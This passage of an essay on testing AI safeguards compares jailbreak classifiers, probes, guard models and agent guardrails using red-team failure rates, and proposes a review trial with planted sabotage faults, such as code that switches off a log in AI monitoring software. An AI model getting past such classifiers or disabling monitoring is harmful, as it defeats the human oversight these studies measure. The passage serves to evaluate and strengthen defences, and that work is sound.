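The low-compute detector can raise many false alarms, because a flagged exchange goes to a second stage for checking rather than being refused. But an attack it misses never reaches that stage, so the researchers made the detector sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

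In the final version, the first detector is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector. As a model produces each token, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results, and a high total suggests dangerous content. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the final decision gave the two scores nearly equal weight.

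The researchers paid outside testers to attack each system. They recorded a serious failure when an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
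| Older system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cheapest system also had the lowest failure rate. Anthropic calls it "substantially more robust" than the original.

### How much 21 failures can show

The older system and the final one had 14 serious failures in total. The final system received 22% of the attempts and had one of the failures. If the two systems were equally secure, it would be expected to have about three, and would have one or none by chance about 15% of the time.

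To find the range of plausible differences, let $r$ be the final system's failure rate divided by the older system's. If the attempts are independent, each of the 14 failures belongs to the final system with probability

$$\pi = \frac{198r}{198r + 695}$$

One failure in 14 gives an exact 95% interval for $\pi$ of 0.0018 to 0.339. Solving for $r$ gives the last row of the next table, and the same method gives the other rows.

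| Comparison | Ratio of failure rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier v older system | 0.47 | 0.05 to 2.1 |
| Two stages v exchange classifier | 0.99 | 0.16 to 10 |
| Two stages with probe v exchange classifier | 0.57 | 0.01 to 11 |
| Two stages with probe v older system | 0.27 | 0.006 to 1.8 |

The best estimate is that the final system cut serious failures by 73%, but the results are also compatible with no difference or an increase of up to 80%. A developer could therefore have called the final system non-inferior to the older one if they had decided in advance to accept any increase short of a doubling, but not if they had set the limit at 50%.

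The comparison between the cheapest and most expensive systems is the most relevant to whether costly safeguards are worth paying for, but it is based on only three failures. The final system could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a hundred times safer than the exchange classifier to eleven times less safe.

If the true ratio is 0.27, a trial would need roughly a million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate the testers worked on the final system, that would take about 8,800 hours per system, compared with the 1,736 hours they spent.

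Even these intervals are too narrow, because the attempts were not independent. A tester who finds a way past a classifier will probably try variations on it. For example, if the older system's 13 failures came from six separate discoveries, the upper limit in the last row would rise from 1.8 to about 4.8. The count of attempts is also slightly circular, because each classifier affected which attempts were counted. The researchers included only users who had more than 5% of their messages refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for other things.

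### Four systems tested in sequence

Anthropic tested the systems one after another, so the comparison resembles surgical studies that used historical controls. The older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little because earlier work found that security depended mainly on the classifier.

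That may be right, but they also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the scoring rules, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped testers find failures, which would make the newer systems look worse. But the researchers also stopped charging attempts against a limited credit, which may have encouraged careless attempts and lowered the failure rate per attempt. They also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so nobody can tell whether the changes together made the newer systems look better or worse.

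Random assignment would have been fairly easy here. The company could have kept two systems running and randomly assigned each new tester to attack one of them, with the same questions and rewards in both groups.

The researchers did run a fair paired test on a smaller question. They set several detectors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary public conversations each, then gave them all the same recorded attacks, about 7,000 exchanges. The probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best, partly because their mistakes overlapped less than the two classifiers' mistakes did. This is better evidence for the probe than the single failure in 198,000 attempts, although recorded attackers can't adapt to a new detector. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

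The compute required certainly fell, but the two-stage design was only part of the reason. The first two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and an updated second classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic announced is relative to the first published version, which refused 0.38% of harmless traffic. Relative to the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one.

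The evidence that the final system is more secure than the exchange classifier is weak. Anthropic still had good reason to adopt it, because it costs about 2% as much and shows no sign of being less secure.

### When the simplest detector fails

Google DeepMind faced the same choice when it wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired test of probes against language models that read and judge each request. The table shows the share of attacks that each of five of the detectors missed.

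| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several messages | Reworded by an AI | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

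Gemini 2.5 Flash, the costlier method, clearly beat the simplest one at detecting attacks in very long prompts. It missed about one in 16, while a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed nearly all of them. But a probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text solved this particular problem at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. A developer who had tested only the simple probe would have concluded that expensive monitoring was necessary.

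Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this depends on their weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The redesigned probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash in the last two categories of prompt. The weighting is sensible for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, but someone more worried about attacks would prefer Flash.

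The best option was to combine the probe with Flash, as at Anthropic. Passing only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. Pro costs more than Flash and missed more attacks of every kind, although it raised fewer false alarms.

### Guards that reason

Many developers now build guard models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a message is harmful, which is slow and expensive. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether this reasoning helps by training two versions of the same small language model on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to reason before giving a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds.

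The version that reasoned scored 81.35 and the version that didn't scored 81.42, on a scale where 100 means no missed harm and no false alarms. Scores varied between runs by up to 0.4 points, so the true difference is probably within about a point. A different type of model, about a third of the size, scored 82.90 without reasoning and needed roughly a hundredth of the computing power.

This is the cleanest comparison of a costly and a simpler safeguard in this section, because the two versions differ only in the reasoning. Na also found a likely explanation for the result. When the reasoning guard generated its reasoning again, its usual verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict seems to have been set before the reasoning began. Na cautions that the standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. If so, the result may not hold for the carefully disguised requests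 that matter most.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for guards that check both images and text. A guard without reasoning averaged 77.31, while two reasoning guards averaged 76.56 and 77.14. The reasoning guards scored slightly higher on three of the smaller text datasets.

Size seems to help guard models more than reasoning does. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that larger models consistently detected more unsafe content than smaller ones in the same family. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply a written policy, GPT-5.5 came first but cost far more than several models with similar scores.

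A developer can avoid most of this cost by running the expensive guard only on answers that a cheaper detector flags. *PGuard* (2026) describes a detector built into the model it protects, which adds 3.6% to the cost of serving text. Running a second large guard model can multiply the serving cost by up to 2.7. Adding an external reasoning guard to the built-in detector raised the average score from 95.16 to 96.72. The detector flagged only 0.215% of answers in a sample of ordinary traffic, so the external guard would rarely have to run.

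### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A sparse autoencoder is a more ambitious way to read a model's internal activity. It has a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions, and researchers hope that each one stands for a concept people can understand. It tries to rebuild the model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ at each token from a few of these directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

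Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction in the dictionary and $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is present; $z_j$ is zero for nearly all directions. Training a dictionary can take hundreds of millions of tokens of text, whereas a linear probe can learn a single concept from a few thousand labelled examples.

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported a test of whether the extra work improves the detection of harmful requests. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including types of attack absent from the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples, and the detectors based on autoencoders did worse. The team had expected the autoencoders to do better on those examples, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should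 be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

The team had invested heavily in autoencoders, so any bias probably favoured them. But the team had also used an autoencoder to clean the data before the test. This revealed, for example, that only the harmless examples contained questions, a pattern the linear probe might otherwise have learned. The cleaning helped both detectors, so the test slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

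One task is weak evidence about a general method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would do better by adding sparse autoencoders. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of data and measured it on another, which prevents a method from winning by luck on the final test.

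The autoencoder was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having it available slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help when the researchers made the data scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. In a direct comparison, it beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks.

Earlier work had found a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how this could have happened. When they let the autoencoder use every token in a text but restricted the ordinary methods to the last one, the autoencoder outperformed them 19.6% of the time. When they also gave the ordinary methods a good way to use every token, that figure fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also says that the choice of baseline matters, but that it may not explain every disagreement between studies.

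The same problem arises when researchers use autoencoders to change a model's behaviour. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) found that the advantage of autoencoders over a simpler method depended heavily on whether the researchers matched the two methods by the size of the intervention or by its effect.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with a kind of placebo, versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. If the standard scores measure real understanding of a model, the ordinary autoencoders should score much higher. They scored 0.90 against 0.87 for how readable the concepts were, 0.72 against 0.69 for detecting known concepts, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing facts.

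The "close to random" directions could still change somewhat during training, and versions with completely fixed directions did worse on some measures. In a separate experiment with artificial data, where the researchers knew the true concepts, three of four types of autoencoder rebuilt 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of those concepts. Rebuilding the activity is therefore a poor surrogate for understanding it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

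Defenders of autoencoders reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that autoencoders' strength is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can't do this directly, because someone has to choose the concept and label examples first. In a discussion beneath the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a better detector, so the result is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right concepts. One of the team replied that if autoencoders are meant to be useful in practice, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

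Both replies are fair, but they concern a different task, and there too the autoencoder needs to be compared with a strong simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues began to make this comparison. They used an autoencoder to find mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in their data, then found that a simple probe could reveal the same faults. Readability may be a better reason to use an autoencoder. *GateWatch* (2026) uses one to build detectors that follow short, readable rules, and reports that the best ordinary probe is more accurate but gives no rule that anyone can check.

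### An extra guardrail that did not always help

Some safeguards for AI agents forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four models on the same office and household tasks with and without such a guardrail, which could block an action and make the agent propose another. With the guardrail, the agents used 6.31 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks.

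| Model | Safety score, office tasks | Completion score, office tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On office tasks, the guardrail made all four models safer, although two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only Gemini seemed to benefit, and that benefit is doubtful because fewer runs were scored with the guardrail. The published percentages match 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without it and 31 in 94 with it. If the missing runs would mostly have failed, the guardrail made no difference on these tasks. The Copenhagen mastectomy trial also had this problem of missing results.

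Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the content of the forecasts. With Qwen on the office tasks, they replaced that content with irrelevant text, and the safety score rose by another 3.5 points while the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7, presumably because the agent did too little to break many rules. Some of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent, which a safeguard that is much cheaper to run could also do. The study did not test such a safeguard, so its results can't establish whether the forecasts are worth their cost.

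*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared an external safeguard for biology questions with two instructions, one telling the model to be careful and one telling it simply to be helpful. Human judges rated the answers without knowing which condition had produced them. Across 49 matched pairs, the external safeguard lowered the harmfulness rating by 0.063 compared with the helpful instruction (95% interval 0.011 to 0.117). But the instruction to be careful, which takes almost no work to add, was often the best option for Claude, while the external safeguard did more for Gemini. A developer who looked only at the comparison with the helpful instruction would have chosen the external safeguard for both models.

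### A costlier method that won

When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can retrain the model, including people who want to remove its safeguards. A developer can add safeguards after the main training or remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand. Filtering is a much bigger commitment, because applying it to an existing model means training the model again from the start.

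*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens, making them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, and Glasziou and colleagues would consider a medical trial unnecessary for an effect of about that size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that another team, Rathi and Radford, also found that filtering takes far more computing power to undo, and that it removes more of the unwanted ability from larger models.

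Resistance to retraining is still a surrogate measure for preventing harm. But it is easy to see why filtering the training data would increase that resistance, since filtering keeps most of the dangerous knowledge out of the model, while a safeguard added later leaves it in.

### Does publication favour cheap methods or new ones?

The next table shows how the researchers made each main comparison and whether they had developed the method that did best.

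| Comparison | Kind of test | Came out ahead | Researchers' own method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, live attackers | Systems tested in sequence | Cheapest system, not significantly | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, recorded attacks | Paired | Probe combined with classifier | Yes |
| Kramár and colleagues | Paired | Probe combined with language model, with overlapping error bars | Yes |
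| Na | Same model trained both ways, three runs each | Neither, so the cheaper is preferable | Yes |
| DeepMind team | Paired, one task | Linear probe | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Paired, 113 tasks | Ordinary methods | No |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained against partly random versions | Nearly equal | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same models with and without the guardrail | Mixed | No |
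| Mahato | Blinded, matched pairs | Depended on the model | Mixed |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Separately trained models | Costlier method | Yes |

Researchers' own methods usually did well in these comparisons, whether they were costly or simple. The comparisons are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how often this happens. The pattern does fit the history of sparse autoencoders, which were costly and new when the favourable results appeared. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies that had found autoencoders unhelpful in practice. The DeepMind team published its negative results as an informal post because it thought they were a poor fit for a paper. Publication therefore seems to favour new methods more than simple ones.

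Simpler safeguards also have an advantage in these comparisons because companies want them to work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported on systems they were putting into use, and each would save a great deal of computing power if the simpler system was good enough. Cunningham and colleagues published their work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers can assess only the tests a company submits. A company that tried a simpler safeguard, found it worse and kept the more complex one would have little reason to report the result.

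## Can audits, training and other human procedures be randomised?

A developer can run two filters on the same recorded attack, but an expert can't audit a project for a day and then for a month without remembering the first audit. Staff who have been trained can't then serve as the untrained group. Human procedures therefore have to be compared across different people, teams or sites. Managers usually send auditors and trainers where they expect trouble, so without random assignment the groups would probably differ from the start. This makes the case for randomising stronger here than for most software safeguards. Researchers in other fields have already randomised audits, inspections and security training, with mixed results.

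### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid these auditors themselves, often paying less than the measurements cost to take. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a more expensive system. A lottery put about half of the 473 plants in the trial under the new system for two years.

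| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the readings | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of them, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

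Engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. In the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The reform cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

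The researchers tested all the changes together, so nobody knows whether a cheaper version would have worked as well. In 2015 Gujarat began to require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network. The new rules also require a second check of the auditors' work (J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*). The trial can't show how well those two changes work without the higher fees and the bonuses.

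An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and a regulator could apply the same remedy by collecting the fees and drawing each auditor by lot from a list of qualified ones. Checking the auditor's work would be harder. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two experts who examine the same model may disagree in good faith about whether it is deceptive. Repeat checks would work best on plain facts, such as whether the developer's monitoring covered every training run it was supposed to cover.

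### Inspections drawn by lot

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has complained or been hurt, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others doesn't isolate the effect of inspections. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so inspections would appear to reduce injuries even if they had no effect.

From 1996 to 2006 California avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In congressional subcommittee testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. He found no significant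 effect on jobs, pay or sales, but the confidence interval for sales ran from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher, so a moderate loss is possible.

Inspectors often find that a company has not been recording all of its injuries and order it to keep better records. The company then logs more injuries even if the workplace has become safer. Levine and his colleagues therefore counted injuries from insurance claims, because an inspection doesn't change a company's reasons for recording those.

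A thorough audit of an AI developer would probably log incidents that a brief one would miss. If a trial compared the two by counting logged incidents, the thorough audits might appear to cause incidents. The researchers would need a count that the auditors can't influence, which they could get by running the same automatic search through the transcripts of both groups.

A later, much larger study used a national lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded it, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those drawn for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result fell just short of statistical significance. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces drawn, and later visited 24% of the others. Allowing for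 this raises the estimated effect of an inspection to about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect at 9% over five years. The longer follow-up and a different method presumably explain the higher figure.

These studies compared inspection with no inspection, or with a smaller chance of one. A second trial in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), came closer to comparing a costly procedure with a simpler one. It doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, and those plants complied only slightly better than the rest. The trial assigned the extra inspections at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. The regulator inspected some of those plants ten times a year, but inspected half of all plants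 less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

Assigning inspections by lottery is a good way to measure their effects, but it decides poorly who gets inspected. AI developers can largely avoid this conflict by inspecting every dangerous project and randomising only how thorough each inspection is.

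### Training that people close within seconds

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

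Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a fake email received training. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to that email. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

Training lowered the share who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% on one about holiday policy. By the end of the trial 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

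More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. None of the four kinds of training was consistently best, so the trial gives little reason to pay for the more elaborate versions. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lain and colleagues, in which training worked no better than an email warning people about the consequences of clicking again.

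Two other findings from San Diego are weaker because the groups compared were not randomised. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had left one unfinished, but careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This suggests that the course has no benefit that fades within a year. The comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit, because the hospital required everyone to take the course.

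This trial resembles an AI developer's situation more closely than the others do, because attackers send phishing emails to AI companies too. A developer could test other habits the same way, for instance by having an agent ask for permissions it doesn't need and recording who approves the request. But a single test would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to detect a fall from 14% to 12.3%, so a company with a few thousand employees would have to repeat the test for months, as the hospital did.

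### When there are only a few developers

In Gujarat, there were hundreds of plants to assign, and the national inspection lottery had thousands of workplaces. AI differs from other fields here because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

Suppose a regulator randomly assigns thorough audits to three of six developers and brief audits to the other three. There are 20 ways to choose the three. If the type of audit made no difference, 2 of those 20 choices would still put the three developers with the fewest incidents in one group and the three with the most in the other. Even complete separation would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, so no ranking of the six could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten developers, five in each group, a significant result is possible, but only if developers from the same group have fewer incidents in at least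 23 of the 25 pairs across the two groups.

Some procedures can't be applied to only part of a company. One example is Anthropic's wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The wait comes up only when there is a new model, so a trial that randomly set it at 14 or 60 days each time would take decades to produce a result. Audits and reviews are easier to randomise, because each company has many projects, teams and systems that can be assigned at random.

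Annual audits in Illinois could be used to compare auditing methods. A law signed in July 2026 requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If each audit covered six areas, such as the security of model weights or the reporting of incidents, eight developers would provide 48 areas a year. Auditors could examine documents in every area and also run tests in some areas chosen by lottery, then run the tests in the other areas the following year. A second auditor could re-examine some of the areas and count the serious problems that the first one missed.

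Both methods would have to satisfy the law. The 48 areas would provide less information than 48 independent cases, because the same managers are responsible for all the areas in one company. But the lottery would add almost no cost, since the developers must pay for audits anyway.

### Uplift trials measure the hazard

AI safety researchers already run randomised trials with people. In an uplift trial, they randomly choose which participants can use an AI model and measure how much it improves performance on a task. The organisation Active Site ran one in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to make a dangerous virus.

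*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each novice worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

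Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The usual formula gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI of about 9 fewer to 6 more successes per hundred people, though that formula is crude with only nine successes. In relative terms, according to Hong and colleagues, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

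The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which was close to significant. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers chose to pool all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But intermediate steps are a surrogate outcome, and the people who got further did not finish more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

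In an article for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial reported that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and participants gained access to one new model, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the end. The researcher argues that trials can't keep up with every release and proposes running one about twice a year, with several models in each, to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. The researcher sees a shortage of skilled staff, rather than money, as the main obstacle.

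The trial measured the hazard from models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it didn't directly test how well the classifiers work. It does put a rough upper limit on their benefit, because if an unguarded model adds at most 6 successes per hundred novices, even a perfect classifier can't prevent more than 6. That limit applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, and it would probably be higher for experts or for the much stronger models available now.

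Researchers could measure the safeguard by adding a third group whose model has its classifiers switched on. Comparing a costly classifier with a cheap one would be far harder. If 16% of people succeeded with the cheap classifier and 13% with the costly one, the trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to detect the difference. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 a person, that would come to more than $50 million, although the true figure would be lower because much of the cost is fixed. Uplift trials are better suited to finding out whether there is a hazard worth guarding against.

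### What the people who run these trials recommend

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies. Only one of the specialists worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and 15 of these randomly assigned people to have access to AI or not. The researchers do not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

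The interviews turned up nine problems and nine possible solutions. A company can change the model during the study without telling anyone, which is the only problem Paskov and colleagues consider truly new to trials of AI. One specialist noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests. Other problems are familiar but worse than usual. For example, people in the group without AI can easily get hold of it, and participants know whether they are using it.

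Most of this also applies to trials of human safety procedures. Reviewers know how much time they have been given, they talk to one another, and the models they review change every few months. Solutions include using fixed versions of the models for the length of a study, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to breaking the rules.

One suggestion, especially useful for costly procedures, is to randomise the order in which people receive them. Companies often introduce a new system in stages anyway, because they can't give it to everybody at once. When OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its research in August 2026, it could have drawn lots to decide which teams came first. Comparing the early teams with the late ones would have required no extra monitoring, though it would have left some teams unmonitored for a few more weeks.

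*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for measuring how AI affects people's performance. They include registering plans in advance, fixing the model version, deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice, and randomising whole groups where people are likely to share AI tools. The guidelines are sensible, but Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that small teams may lack the resources to do so.

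They also recommend a stricter standard of evidence for new claims. Chance alone should produce a result at least as large as the one observed less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%, although they would relax this for very large registered trials. A trial needs about 70% more participants to meet the stricter standard. The standard seems reasonable when a company claims that its product makes people more productive, but in a trial of a dangerous capability it would make a real hazard easier to miss.

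### A trial of two lengths of review

Suppose a company's AI agents write changes to the software that contains and monitors its research models. An expert spends an hour reviewing each change before the company uses it. The company wants to know whether 15 minutes would be enough.

Real sabotage would be too rare to count, so a separate team plants faults, such as a line of code that switches off a log, in one change out of every ten. The company removes the faults after the review. This design borrows from both the fake phishing emails and the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

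| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit assigned by lot | One reviewer's week |
| Costly procedure | 60 minutes for each change |
| Simpler alternative | 15 minutes for each change |
| Outcome | Share of planted faults that the reviewer misses |
| Non-inferiority margin | 5 more missed faults per hundred |
| Size | 40 reviewers for 20 weeks, with 25 changes a week each |

The lottery assigns whole weeks because a reviewer who switched between the two lengths several times a day would probably carry habits from one to the other. Each reviewer works ten weeks at each length, in random order, so differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel out.

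The trial covers 20,000 changes, 2,000 of which contain a planted fault. If both kinds of review miss 20% of the faults, about 1,000 faults per group give an 80% chance of showing that the shorter review is within the margin. If the hour-long reviews missed 20% and the short ones 22%, the confidence interval would extend beyond the margin, to 5.6 extra misses per hundred faults, and the company would have to keep the longer review.

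If the company makes 100,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 has a real dangerous fault, there are ten such faults a year. With a margin of five extra misses per hundred, the shorter review could let through one more of them every two years, and it would save 75,000 hours of expert time a year. A company that thought a single missed fault could be catastrophic might accept only two extra misses per hundred, and would then need about 6,300 planted faults in each group.

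The trial would use less reviewing time than the company's current practice. Reviewing all 20,000 changes for an hour each takes 20,000 hours, whereas the trial would take 12,500. The 7,500 hours saved would leave nearly four hours to prepare each planted fault, and AI models could probably write many of them.

The short reviews might let real faults through during the trial. The trial could still include the most dangerous changes if reviewers in both groups worked on copies that the company never uses, while other experts reviewed the originals in full. The company should also record how long reviewers spend, because if those given an hour usually finish in 20 minutes, the trial will be too likely to find the shorter review just as good.

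Planted faults are still a surrogate for real ones. They include only the kinds of sabotage that the planting team can think of, and a reviewer who expects a fault in every tenth change will look harder than one who has not seen a fault for a year. Planting a fault in one of every hundred changes would be more realistic, but the trial would then need 200,000 changes.

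## Should a safety measure wait for trial evidence?

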